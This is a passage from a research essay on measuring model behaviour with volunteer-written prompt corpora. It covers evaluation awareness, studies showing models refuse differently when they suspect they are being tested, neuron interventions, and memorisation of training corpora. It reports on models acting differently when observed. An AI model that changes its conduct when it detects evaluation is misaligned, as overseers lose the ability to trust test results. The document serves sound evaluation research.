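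Statements about being tested can also be hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguishes between inferring that the user intends to evaluate the model and noticing that a question looks like a test question. A model that writes "this is a standard exam problem" before helping with homework has done only the second. The paper's judge agreed with a human reader on 47 of 50 reasoning traces, but the researchers had chosen 35 of the 50 because the judge had flagged them. The check is therefore weak evidence of how many cases the judge misses in a large collection where almost every trace is unflagged.

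If OpenAssistant prompts seemed as ordinary to a model as ChatGPT traffic did to GPT-5.2, our researcher would expect about two in 10,000 responses to include a statement that the model was being tested. A judge could easily flag more responses than that by mistake, so the researcher would have to read the flagged reasoning herself, if she could get it.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

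Most of the evidence on behaviour concerns harmful requests. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 such requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Because compliance fell in both cases, the models may have become more cautious after any reminder that the response mattered, rather than because they were being observed.

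Nayan and colleagues included 120 harmless prompts as a control, resending each one unchanged to check for random variation. The results confirm that their measurements were stable, but our researcher can't use them to tell whether mentioning grading changes how a model answers an everyday question.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when their reasoning returned to the suspicion that they were being evaluated. The paper does not conclude that the suspicion caused the refusals, because these runs may have differed from the others in other ways.

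Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested the connection between stated awareness and refusal more directly. They found 5,000 neurons (individual units in a model) whose activity changed when the model wrote about being tested, and held them at their usual level for other text. The share of responses that mentioned being tested fell to at most 1.4%, from 12.6–51.8% depending on the model and benchmark. In the model QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even where the original response had not mentioned a test. Statements about being tested accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals.

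About half of the drop came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. Some of the neurons involved in recognising tests therefore also help produce refusals, so changing them affects both. If refusals fall when test awareness is suppressed, the size of the fall can overstate how much the model was reacting to the test. It is unclear whether the same problem affects claims of human experience, which have no obvious connection with refusal.

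Researchers also disagree about the size of the effect. Heidari and colleagues cite one 2026 paper and another that, according to their titles, find respectively that evaluation awareness has limited effect on behaviour and that models score as safer if they have information about how evaluations are designed. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

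### An experiment on volunteer-written prompts

No published study appears to have measured evaluation awareness on OpenAssistant, Dolly or No Robots. A researcher could do so fairly easily. She would take opening prompts from each corpus and from WildChat, all in the same language and of similar length and date, and have the model answer them. She would then show each exchange to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it came from a test, with separate questions about the exchange's purpose and its origin.

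Asking a model whether a prompt is a test probably makes it more likely to label prompts from any source as tests, so the difference between OpenAssistant and WildChat would be more informative than either percentage alone. If the model labelled 5% of WildChat prompts and 10% of OpenAssistant prompts as tests, about 435 prompts from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Including a set of mathematics problems would show whether the model could recognise an obvious test.

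The difference between the shares of prompts that a model labels as tests in two corpora is a lower limit on the total variation distance between them, as it would be for any classifier. That distance is at least 0.93 between OpenAI's traditional tests and its ChatGPT traffic. If the shares for OpenAssistant and WildChat differed by only five percentage points, the distance could still be large, because the model's labels might not reflect most of the differences between the two corpora.

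To find out whether recognition matters, she would also have to vary it. She could send each prompt once with a line saying that a grader will assess the answer and once with a neutral line of the same length, then compare how often the model claims human experiences. Detecting a rise from 0.3% to 0.6% would take about 7,800 responses to each version, and her corpus is large enough for that. A null result would suggest that explicit mentions of grading have little effect on these claims, though a model could still react to subtler signs of a test.

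### When the model has learned the recorded answers

OpenAssistant, Dolly, No Robots and HH-RLHF were all published for training assistants, so a tested model may have been trained on both the prompts and the recorded answers. The same applies to classifiers. SafeThinker, for example, was trained on Dolly and OpenAssistant entries, so testing it on those entries would probably understate its false alarm rate.

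Training on a corpus causes errors in an evaluation when the model treats the exact prompts in the corpus differently from similar prompts it has never seen. If training makes the model politer with everyone, that isn't an error, because the politeness is part of how the deployed model behaves.

Let m be the share of corpus prompts for which the model follows the recorded answer, c the share of those answers that show the behaviour, and r₀ the model's rate on similar unseen prompts. If the model behaves normally on the rest, the measured rate is

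(1 − m) · r₀ + m · c

Suppose r₀ is 0.3% and the model follows the recorded answer for 10% of the prompts. If none of those answers claims a human experience, the measured rate is 0.27%. If 5% of those answers do, because volunteers wrote about their own lives, the measured rate is 0.77%. For a rare behaviour, a little memorisation can raise the rate far more than it can lower it.

Familiarity with a prompt could also help a model recognise it as a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), models classified mathematics problems and WildChat prompts as tests or real use and explained why. The categories for those explanations include memorisation and formatting.

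The most direct check is to collect new prompts under the same guidelines and compare how often each behaviour occurs on the old and new prompts. This works well for common behaviours such as refusals. But if a behaviour occurs in only 0.3% of responses, 1,000 new prompts would produce about three cases, too few for a useful comparison.

Paraphrasing the old prompts is cheaper, but a change in the results doesn't prove that the model had memorised the originals. Nayan and colleagues paraphrased the questions in a published test of evaluation awareness without trying to make them harder. Accuracy fell significantly for 13 of 36 models, and the paraphrases pushed different models in opposite directions. Our researcher would need to paraphrase some fresh prompts as well, and calculate

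(old original − old paraphrase) − (fresh original − fresh paraphrase)

where each term is a rate. The second bracket estimates the effect of rewording alone, so what remains is better evidence of memorisation.

Prompts collected later help only if they became public after the model's training data ended. OpenAssistant's second release doesn't help with current models, because its messages also date from 2023. Recent conversations in ShareChat or WildChat may be late enough for some models, but a difference between old and new conversations could also reflect changes in what people ask.

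With access to a model's probabilities, a researcher can check for exposure without looking at its behaviour. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

where tᵢ is the i-th token. Unusually low perplexity on the corpus suggests that the model has seen it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses this check on the same published test that Nayan and colleagues paraphrased, with other questions from the same dataset as a baseline. For OpenAssistant, the baseline should be newly written prompts of the same kind, because clear, error-free text is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it.

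Companies seldom provide these probabilities for text that the user supplies. Our researcher could instead search the model's responses for long runs of words that also appear in the volunteers' recorded replies, starting with the 30 responses her judge flagged. If several of them repeated a volunteer's anecdote, she would know that part of her 0.3% came from the corpus.
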